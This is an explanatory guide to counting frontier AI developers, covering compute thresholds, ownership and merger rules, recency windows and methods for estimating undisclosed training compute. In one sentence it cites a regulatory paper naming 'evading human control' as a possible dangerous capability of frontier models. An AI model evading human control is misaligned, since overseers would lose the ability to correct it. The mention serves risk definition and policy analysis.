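# How to Define a Frontier AI Developer When Counting Them

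## What must be decided before frontier developers can be counted

A frontier AI developer is, loosely, an organization that builds some of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its day. There is no generally agreed definition more precise than that, and the number of frontier developers depends on the definition used. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, listed 33 models that had each taken an estimated 10^25 or more arithmetic operations to train. Twelve organizations built them: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei, Inflection and Saudi Aramco. Only two of the twelve had a listed model with an estimate above 10^26, xAI with Grok-3 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Google did not, partly because no figure was available for several of their newest models.

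The difference matters most where a law attaches duties to advanced models. Kumar and Manning (2025) warn in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that a government which underestimates how many models its threshold will cover may build too little capacity to enforce its rules or burden more companies than it should.

### Compute, benchmarks and indices

These models are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes this process for a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The model starts by predicting the next word of a text at random, and its predictions improve as it is trained on millions or billions of documents. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. It is measured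 in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOPS, where the last letter stands for "per second", is a speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the distinction as one between a stock and a flow. It gives one petaFLOPS as 10^15 operations a second, which comes to about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day. At that speed, one machine would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such machines would reach it in under twelve days, and would reach 10^26 in about four months. Some writers use "FLOPs" for the amount, so the reader often has to work out the meaning from context.

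Researchers also write 10^25 as 1e25, and 4.6 × 10^26 as 4.6e26. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, since 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly ten. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is 46 times the 10^25 line, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude above it. Factors are a natural way to compare training compute because it grows by multiplication. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year over the past decade, which is a full order of magnitude about every year and a half.

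People use compute to rank models because more of it tends to produce better ones. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that estimate, for a given amount of compute and data, how well a model will predict the next word, and models that do this well tend to do well at many other tasks. But in 2023 the UK government reported research suggesting that better algorithms had been roughly halving the compute needed for a given result every year, so training with 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model than it used to.

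A benchmark measures ability more directly. It is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) or GPQA (hard science questions), and the result is usually a percentage. Any one benchmark covers only some abilities, and it no longer separates the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model to try to avoid both problems. The useful quantity is the difference between two models' scores on the same index, because a single score of, say, 150 means little by itself.

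### How "frontier" acquired its meanings

The word "frontier" became common in AI policy in 2023, with several meanings. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples included helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control. The word "could" matters because they wanted safety practices to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They judged that no model then in use appeared to have such capabilities, so a definition that required them would have put the number of frontier developers in 2023 at zero.

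They did not claim to know what counts as "sufficiently dangerous", and they conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulation. As a first way to find candidates, they proposed looking at models trained with a very large amount of compute, and an appendix gives 10^26 FLOP as an example.

Other definitions compare a model with its rivals, regardless of danger. Google's 2023 post *Frontier Model Forum*, which announced the industry body of that name, gives the Forum's original definition of frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this covers only models that surpass all existing ones. For its summit later that year, the UK government chose "match or exceed", which also includes models that equal the leader. Its examples were the models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, from OpenAI,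 Anthropic and Google. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adopts much the same wording and calls any organization that develops such models a frontier AI developer. He also quotes a looser definition from Shevlane and colleagues, under which a model need only come close to the average of the most capable existing models and differ from them in some way, such as design.

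None of these formulas specifies how close a model must come to count as a match. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now gives a figure in months, as does *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

Scale became a separate definition of "frontier" mainly through law. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the main texts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set 10^26 operations as a provisional threshold for which general-purpose models companies had to report. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The order's term was "dual-use foundation model" and the Act's is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", but writers on frontier AI have borrowed the numbers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards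 for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) treats a model as frontier if it exceeds the EU's 10^25 or meets an alternative test. Schuett notes that one could apply the "match or exceed" definition by setting a threshold of 10^26, which he says was more than any existing model had used at the time.

The three meanings are connected because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes, compute is used as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Someone who counts developers by compute may therefore be trying to answer a question about danger, which compute measures only indirectly.

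Usage of "frontier AI" still varies. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition and adds to the usual readings a critical view that "frontier" is partly hype that draws attention from actual harms to hypothetical ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no compute threshold. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) introduces "frontier AI" as "a term sometimes used".

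### The five parts of a counting rule

The word "frontier" does not determine which developers to count, so a count needs an explicit rule. A complete rule specifies the unit, the measure, the cutoff, the dates and what evidence is accepted. Changing any one of these can change the result.

Anyone counting frontier developers must decide what unit to count, which might be a model, a company or a corporate group. Epoch AI treats Google and Google DeepMind as one developer, and counting them separately could give a different total from the same models.

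The measure is the quantity used to compare the units. The usual candidates are training compute, a benchmark score and an index score, though regulators have also used revenue and spending. Brundage and colleagues prefer capabilities because they relate more directly to risk, but acknowledge that proxies such as compute are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

The cutoff is the value a unit must reach on that measure to be counted. In the opening example, changing only the cutoff reduced the count from twelve to two.

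A count of frontier developers needs a date and a recency window, which limits how old a qualifying model may be. Without the window, an organization that trained a single large model years ago would stay in the total indefinitely. The counter must also choose whether to date a model by its training, announcement or release, because these can be months apart. The mid-2025 list, for example, included Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it.

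The standard of evidence is the decision people most often leave unstated. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, with varying confidence. Epoch AI labels its 1.5 × 10^26 figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 probable. Excluding speculative estimates leaves one developer above 10^26 instead of two.

### Cutoffs that stay and cutoffs that move

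A fixed cutoff stays the same as the field advances, while a relative cutoff moves with the leader. Suppose, for example, that four developers have made the training runs below, and that each multiplies its largest run by five over the next year.

| Developer | Largest run, year 1 (FLOP) | Largest run, year 2 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| B | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| C | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
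| D | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Count at or above 10^25 | 3 | 4 |
| Count at or above one tenth of the largest run | 3 | 3 |

Both rules give a count of three developers in the first year. In the second, D crosses the fixed line but stays below the relative line, which has risen to 5 × 10^25. If A instead grows tenfold, to 10^27, and the others grow as before, the relative line rises to 10^26. C then falls below it even though C's largest run has grown fivefold, and the relative count drops to two while the fixed count rises to four.

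Kumar and Manning, who call the two kinds "absolute" and "frontier-connected" thresholds, project the same divergence for real models. They estimate that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of April 2025, and their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165. For models within one order of magnitude of the largest run to date, their median forecast stays between 14 and 16 a year. These figures differ partly because 165 is a running total and 14 to 16 is a yearly count. But Kumar and Manning also expect the number of new models above the fixed threshold to rise each year, so the type of threshold explains part of the difference too.

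A cutoff can move down too. Because better algorithms get more out of the same compute, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a FLOP threshold might fall over time by a formula based on how newer models perform on standard benchmarks. Such a threshold would include smaller training runs each year, regardless of what the leading developer did.

### Counting models and counting developers

Kumar and Manning's figures are for models, not companies. On the mid-2025 list OpenAI has eight models, Google six and Anthropic five, so three developers account for 19 of the 33. Another listed model from any of them would raise the model count by one but leave the developer count at twelve. To count developers, one checks whether each organization's best model on the chosen measure passes the threshold. The total then rises only when a new organization passes, and falls only when one drops below a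 moving threshold or out of the recency window.

Counting models also requires deciding whether to count variants separately. Developers and others often build many versions on one base model, and Epoch AI does not separately count those built on Llama 3.1-405B. Its total is closer to a count of distinct training runs, which keeps a popular base model from inflating it.

Compute figures can put an upper limit on the number of developers at the very top. If the largest training run of a year used half of all the compute spent on training released models, at most two runs of that size can have taken place. Kumar and Manning give 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of 2023, Gemini Ultra, out of 1.35 × 10^26 for all the models in their data. That is 37 percent, which also allows at most two runs of that size. The limit applies only to runs that large, and a rule that admits smaller ones can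 yield many more developers.

### Four families of rules

Most ways of counting frontier developers belong to one of four families, two based on compute and two usually based on scores. A fixed compute threshold includes every organization that has trained a model with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A relative compute threshold includes those whose largest training run used at least some fraction, often a tenth, of the compute used in the largest run to date. A score-gap rule limits how many points an organization's best model can trail the leading model on a benchmark or capability index. If the limit is five points and the leading model scores 150, an organization needs a model that scores at least 145. A time-lag rule limits how far behind the leading model an organization can be in time. Under a twelve-month limit, an organization qualifies in October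 2026 if its best score at least equals the highest score that any model had reached by October 2025.

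## Which organizations to count, and when they enter and leave

Databases of AI progress mostly list models, so anyone who wants a number of developers has to derive it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), for example, projects how many models will pass various compute levels by 2030 but leaves the number of developers to future work. Counting developers from a list of models requires assigning each model to an organization, deciding what kinds of model can qualify an organization as a frontier developer, and choosing when organizations enter and leave the count.

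### Parents, subsidiaries and partners

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023), and for nine years it owned two large AI research groups. In April 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the two were becoming a single unit. If both had qualified as frontier developers before then, a count of laboratories would have fallen from two to one that month, while a count of parent companies would have stayed at one. The parent company is the safer unit for a series covering several years, because reorganizations inside a company do not change the count. The laboratory is the better unit for counting the separate teams that can train frontier models, since the merger would have left one fewer.

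A parent company here means one that controls the developer, usually by owning most or all of it. A company that only invests in a developer or supplies its computers is not its parent. Microsoft has done both for OpenAI, but OpenAI is not its subsidiary, and Epoch AI examined the two separately when it searched for models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's mid-2025 list contains no Microsoft model, so treating the two companies as one would not change the total of twelve developers. If Microsoft had trained a qualifying model, the total would have been thirteen under a control rule but still twelve if partners counted as one developer.

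A developer can change owners while its work continues. In February 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI company xAI, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes. Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reports that Musk said in May that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company, and Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) dates the name change to July. A database might therefore list Grok-3 under xAI and a later Grok model under SpaceX. Anyone who matches organizations by name would then mistake the new owner for a new developer. A succession rule prevents this by giving the acquirer the acquired developer's models and its place in the count. If the acquirer is already in the count, the two are counted as one developer.

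A count also needs a rule for joint models. SpaceX and Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, launched their joint model Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX did not complete its purchase of Cursor until 14 August. The model therefore had two independent developers for several weeks. Anyone who counted both companies could have reported one more developer at the end of July than at the end of August, with no change in who was training which models.

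EU law generally assigns each model to a single organization. Under the AI Act, the "provider" of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that commissions a model from another company and markets it is the provider. For a consortium, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, although the Commission would decide case by case.

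### Models built on another organization's model

Many organizations take a model whose weights another developer has published and train it further. A count can include only the organization that trained the original model, or also those that modify it and have done enough work of their own.

The European Commission treats an organization that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission made the threshold relative because training compute is typically proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. Training on the same additional data therefore takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat the two unequally.

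If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed amount applies instead. The amount is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model is in the Act's "systemic risk" category, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

An organization that modifies a systemic-risk model and passes the test also becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, even if it has never used 10^25 FLOP itself. Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu's GLM-4 was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would pass by using more than 4 × 10^24. For Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, the modifier would need about 1.3 × 10^25.

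The test is an indicative criterion in guidelines that do not bind the courts. When the European Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it thought few modifications might meet the test at the time. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Less than a year later, Cursor apparently far exceeded the EU's threshold with Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original model's, or about nine times the EU's threshold. For Composer 2.5, built on the same base, Cursor says its own share was 85 percent, which is between five and six times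 the original. These are the company's own figures, and it had a reason to stress its contribution after users noticed the references to Kimi.

The one-third test establishes who made a model, but whether the model is advanced enough to count depends on its total training compute. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for 15 percent of Composer 2.5's compute, the total passes 10^25 FLOP as long as Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If only Cursor's own training counts, Kimi K2.5 must have taken more than about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Cursor to pass.

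The main argument for leaving modifiers out is that they depend on other developers. Composer 2.5, for example, would not exist without Moonshot's published weights. This dependence matters if the count is meant to show how many organizations could produce a frontier model unaided. But if it is meant to show how many organizations control such models and decide how to release them, it is hard to justify leaving out a company that did most of the training. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, so anyone who counts corporate groups no longer has to decide whether to count Cursor separately. Cursor has also said that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so it may not remain a modifier for long.

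### Variants by the same developer

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3. Epoch AI counts the two as one model in its projections because only V3 involved a new base training run. Similarly, the European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large initial training run and to include everything the same provider does to the model afterwards.

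Rules of this kind are hard to apply when developers do not disclose which models they built on. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built each on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If o1 and o3 share a base model, or if either shares one with another model on the list, Epoch has counted one training run more than once.

The number of developers is the same either way, but variants affect how long a developer stays in a count that has a recency window. Suppose a developer releases a new base model in January 2025 and a further-trained version of it in December 2025, and that a June 2026 count looks back twelve months. The developer is counted only if the variant is a qualifying release. One could let a variant extend a developer's stay only if its further training passes the one-third test. This would fit how developers now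 work better than ignoring all further training, but it requires compute figures that are often missing.

### Video models

Three models on Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. Removing them cuts the count from 33 models to 30, but the number of developers stays at twelve because OpenAI and Google also have language models on the list.

The choice could matter for a company whose only very large model generates video. Epoch AI believes that Kling and Seedance, two other video models, are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot rule out that they are above it. ByteDance, which makes Seedance, is already on the list. An estimate above 10^25 FLOP for Kling would add its developer, Kuaishou, as the thirteenth, but only under a rule that counts video models.

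The European Commission defines general-purpose models fairly broadly. It presumes that a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. It excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, however much compute went into them. A count of general-purpose AI developers would probably be cleaner if it covered only those that make language models, since video models are usually narrower and are harder to compare with language models on the same benchmarks.

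### Announced and internal models

Epoch AI listed Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while the model was still in training, a preliminary estimate based on the size of the model and its training data. Including Behemoth did not change the number of developers at a threshold of 10^25, because Meta also qualified with Llama 3.1-405B. At a threshold of 5 × 10^25, the developers with a qualifying listed estimate were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and Meta qualified only because of Behemoth. Counting announced models would therefore have given five developers at that threshold, while requiring a release would have given four.

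A developer can change or abandon a model after announcing it. Anyone who counts announced models therefore needs a rule for removing them, such as a deadline for the developer to release the model or confirm that training has finished.

Outsiders may not know about models that a developer keeps entirely to itself. Epoch AI looked for large models among recent releases, leaderboard entries and popular downloads, where a secret model would not appear. It thinks the largest models of any period are generally publicly known. If that is correct, secret models have only a limited effect on a count of developers. Secrecy may still delay a developer's entry into the count, and it can distort measures of how far others are behind the leader.

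"Released" also has a broad meaning in EU law. Offering a model through an app or an API counts as placing it on the market. Using it internally counts too if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that never let outsiders use its best model directly could therefore still count as its provider.

### When a developer enters

The year a developer first appears in the count can depend on whether it enters when training starts, when the model is announced or when the model is released. Epoch AI takes 100 days as a typical length for the largest training runs, based partly on Grok-3, the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. If training took about 100 days, it must have begun by late November 2024. The number of developers above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024 would therefore be zero by release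 date and at least one by start of training.

Regulators tend to prefer the early date because they want to act before a model is in use. California's frontier AI law, for instance, covers a developer once it has begun training a large enough model. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

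Outsiders rarely see any of this, and a planned run may stop short of the threshold. Release is the most practical date for a public count because anyone can check it, though the count will always be somewhat out of date.

### When a developer leaves

The simplest rule is to keep every developer in the count once it has qualified. Alternatively, the count can drop a developer when its last qualifying model becomes too old, or when an event such as closure or acquisition ends its work.

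These rules can give very different results for a company like Inflection, an American start-up. It released Inflection-2 in November 2023 and Inflection-2.5 in March 2024. Later that March, two of its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft. A rule that removes only companies that close or are acquired would keep Inflection in the count, because neither happened. Epoch AI still had Inflection on its list in mid-2025, as expected, since the list covered every model that had ever passed the threshold.

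A 12-month recency window would have removed Inflection in March 2025, and a 24-month window in March 2026. Someone willing to judge whether a developer can still do frontier training could have removed it in March 2024. Such judgements are sometimes right well before a window takes effect, but two people may judge the same company differently. If they use the same window, they will at least get the same result.

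Even the date when the window expires depends on which model qualified. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. It said Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch AI put Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP, assuming that a better model had used at least as much compute as its predecessor. Without that assumption, Inflection's last qualifying model is Inflection-2, and a twelve-month window expires in November 2024. If the threshold also requires more than 10^25 FLOP, as the EU's does, and the reported figure is taken literally, Inflection never qualified and the list has eleven developers.

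Under a rule based on models, Microsoft would become a frontier developer with the first qualifying model of its own. Hiring Inflection's staff did not by itself make it one, because Inflection had trained the qualifying models.

Under the EU's rules, a provider's duties last for the model's whole life, including its time on the market and in use, so there is no recency window. A provider can leave the systemic-risk category if it persuades the European Commission that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects that standard to rise as capabilities improve.

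### Cumulative and active counts

A cumulative count includes every organization that has ever qualified. An active count includes only those that have qualified within the recency window. If w is the length of the window, the two counts at a date t are:

- cumulative count = number of developers with at least one qualifying release on or before t
- active count = number of developers with at least one qualifying release after t − w and on or before t

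The cumulative count includes every developer that has ever released a qualifying model, so it cannot fall. An active count also subtracts developers that leave, so it can rise or fall.

A published cumulative total can still go down if somebody corrects the data or changes the counting rule. For example, a new compute estimate might put a model below the threshold, or the counter might decide to treat two developers as one after a merger. The earlier totals then need to be recalculated in the same way before anyone compares them with the new one.

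Suppose that four developers release the following qualifying models, and that the threshold is fixed.

| Developer | Qualifying releases |
|---|---|
| J | March 2023, February 2024, March 2025 |
| K | June 2023, September 2024, January 2026 |
| L | November 2023 |
| M | May 2024 |

The three counts at the end of each year are then:

| Date | Cumulative | Active, 24 months | Active, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
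| 31 December 2023 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 31 December 2024 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 31 December 2025 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

One could report from these releases that the number of frontier developers rose from three to four and stayed there, that it rose and then fell back to three, or that it held steady and then fell to one.

The collapse is partly an artefact of the twelve-month window. Developer K is absent from that count at the end of 2025 because sixteen months pass between its second and third models, though it may have been training the new model for much of that time. It returns in January 2026. The 24-month window keeps K in the count throughout, but it also keeps L until November 2025, even if L gave up frontier work soon after its only release.

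A window should therefore be longer than the usual gap between an active developer's qualifying models. Twelve months is more than enough when developers release one every few months. If only new base models qualify, the gaps are longer, so 18 or 24 months is safer.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list names twelve organizations. Its *Leading AI companies*, an overview of the current field, refers to "a handful" of companies building the most powerful systems, and its data on computing use cover five leading labs. The list is longer partly because it keeps every organization that ever qualified, though the criteria also differ in other ways.

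It also helps to publish entries and exits alongside the total. In the example, the twelve-month count is three at the end of both 2023 and 2024, even though L left and M entered in between.

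## Estimating training compute that developers do not publish

A compute threshold is hard to apply because most models have no compute figure. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields of its database, only 1,429 of 3,731 models have a value for training compute, and some of those values are estimates. Outsiders can estimate training compute in four main ways, depending on what the developer has disclosed.

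### Counting operations

The most direct method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting a token takes about two operations for every parameter (roughly, every weight in the model), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

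Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Going through the same data twice doubles the compute.

Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only the active ones. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. Someone who used the total number of parameters would get 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly count the developer as above both.

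### Chips, time and money

If the developer discloses its hardware instead, the formula is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × duration

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

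Training Llama 2-70B took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which have a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 8 percent less than the first method gave. This check is possible for few recent closed models. Even when the chip is known, its speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so the estimate can be uncertain by a factor of two if the format is unknown.

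Sometimes the only evidence available is the cost of training. Dividing that cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If the cost was $30 million and the price was $2 per chip-hour, training used 15 million chip-hours, which on H100s at 40 percent utilization is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

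Other reasonable assumptions give very different results. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that a similar chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Spending $20 million at $3.00 an hour and 30 percent utilization gives 7 × 10^24 FLOP, while spending $90 million at $1.50 and 50 percent gives 1.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI settled on a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which just fits between the two usual thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

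### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses none of this, the remaining evidence is the model's performance. Epoch AI uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, showing how scores rise with compute. To estimate the compute of another model, Epoch finds the amount that matches the model's score on each benchmark's curve and takes the median of these amounts.

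Suppose, for example, that the curve for one benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(x − 24)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. A score of 85 percent then implies 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 90 percent implies 2.9 × 10^25, and 95 percent implies 9.2 × 10^25. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a few points that a developer gained through better prompting could multiply the estimate several times. Using the median of many benchmarks reduces this problem, but only if the model hasn't come close to the maximum on most of them.

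Epoch tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The test was small. Epoch's table has seven estimates, all for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with published weights, and the errors may differ for closed models. Two of the seven estimates would each have wrongly added a model to a count of those above 10^25 FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25.

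The method also goes out of date, because algorithms keep improving and a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used to train newer ones. Epoch tried to limit this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it gave no figure for the later Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, which score higher because they do extra computation while answering.

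More recent evidence supports that caution. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text before any further training. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being released almost three years apart, though a change in how text is split into tokens may distort the comparison. Estimating GPT-5.2's pretraining compute from its benchmark scores would probably have produced too high a figure.

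A count based on compute is also partly a count based on benchmarks when some of the compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores. On Epoch's mid-2025 list of 33 models, seven estimates come from scores and two more rely partly on them. These estimates don't change which developers pass 10^25, because each of those developers also has a model whose estimate draws on other evidence. They do matter at 5 × 10^25, because the only OpenAI model above that threshold is GPT-4.5, and its figure of 6.4 × 10^25 comes from benchmark scores. If a compute rule at that threshold and a benchmark rule both included OpenAI, their agreement would be weak evidence that either was right. Epoch AI advises against using such estimates to study how compute relates to performance, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

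### What the total includes

Two people who know everything about a model's training can still disagree about its compute if they count different stages or models. Epoch AI's total covers pretraining (the first and usually largest stage), fine-tuning, and the training of any existing model that the developer built on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, also counts the compute used for the final model across all stages. Under its guidance, reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), developers need to report only one significant figure. At that precision, 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 both become 1 × 10^25, so a developer could meet the requirement without revealing whether its model was above the EU's threshold.

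Legal and research definitions of training compute differ mainly over synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include the compute used to generate it, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. Denain and Wu treat that compute as part of research, outside the final training run. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data and 8 × 10^24 to train a model on it. The model exceeds 10^25 FLOP under the EU's definition but not under Denain and Wu's. DataHub's copy of Epoch's data lists a separate field for synthetic-data compute, so anyone counting developers can add that compute where the field is filled in.

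California's law explicitly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed, in its total for training compute. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate than compute for pretraining because much of it is used to generate the attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while learning from it takes six, so the simple formula is wrong for attempts that the developer generates and then discards. Hardware estimates have problems too. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Applying the pretraining figure to all of a developer's chip-hours would therefore overstate the total, possibly by a lot.

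None of these research definitions includes experiments or unreleased models, although these account for most of the spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent over roughly the following year. Assigning all research compute to the released models could raise their totals by as much as a factor of ten. The true factor is probably smaller, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so each dollar buys fewer operations.

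### From uncertain estimates to a count

Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database by its likely error. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31, each as a 90 percent interval. A single label covers the model's training compute, size and amount of training data, and reflects whichever is least certain. The true value behind a "Confident" estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore range from 3.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25.

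A simple count treats every model as definitely above or below the threshold. It is better to give each developer a probability of being above it and add the probabilities. For example, Claude Opus 4 is listed at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Because errors in compute multiply, the natural midpoint of that range is the geometric mean of its ends, which is 10^26. If the error is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model passed 10^26 is about one half, so Anthropic should add 0.5 to the count instead of 1.

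For other models, one can assume a bell-shaped error on the logarithmic scale. If the estimate is E, the threshold is T, and the 90 percent interval extends by a factor f in each direction, then:

chance of exceeding T = Φ(1.645 × log(E/T) / log(f))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to each developer's largest estimate on the mid-2025 list. The list's labels differ from the database's, so the factors are assumptions: 3 for estimates marked "High-precision" and 5, the upper end of the benchmark test's interval, for those marked "Low-precision".

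| Developer | Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Chance above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 99% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 10^26 (midpoint) | 50% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 32% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 24% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 16% |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 15% |
| Six others combined | | | 10% |

The expected number of developers is about 2.5, compared with two in the simple count. The calculation probably underestimates OpenAI and Google, whose newest models have no figures on the list. It may overestimate Zhipu because it doesn't account for how many chips the company had.

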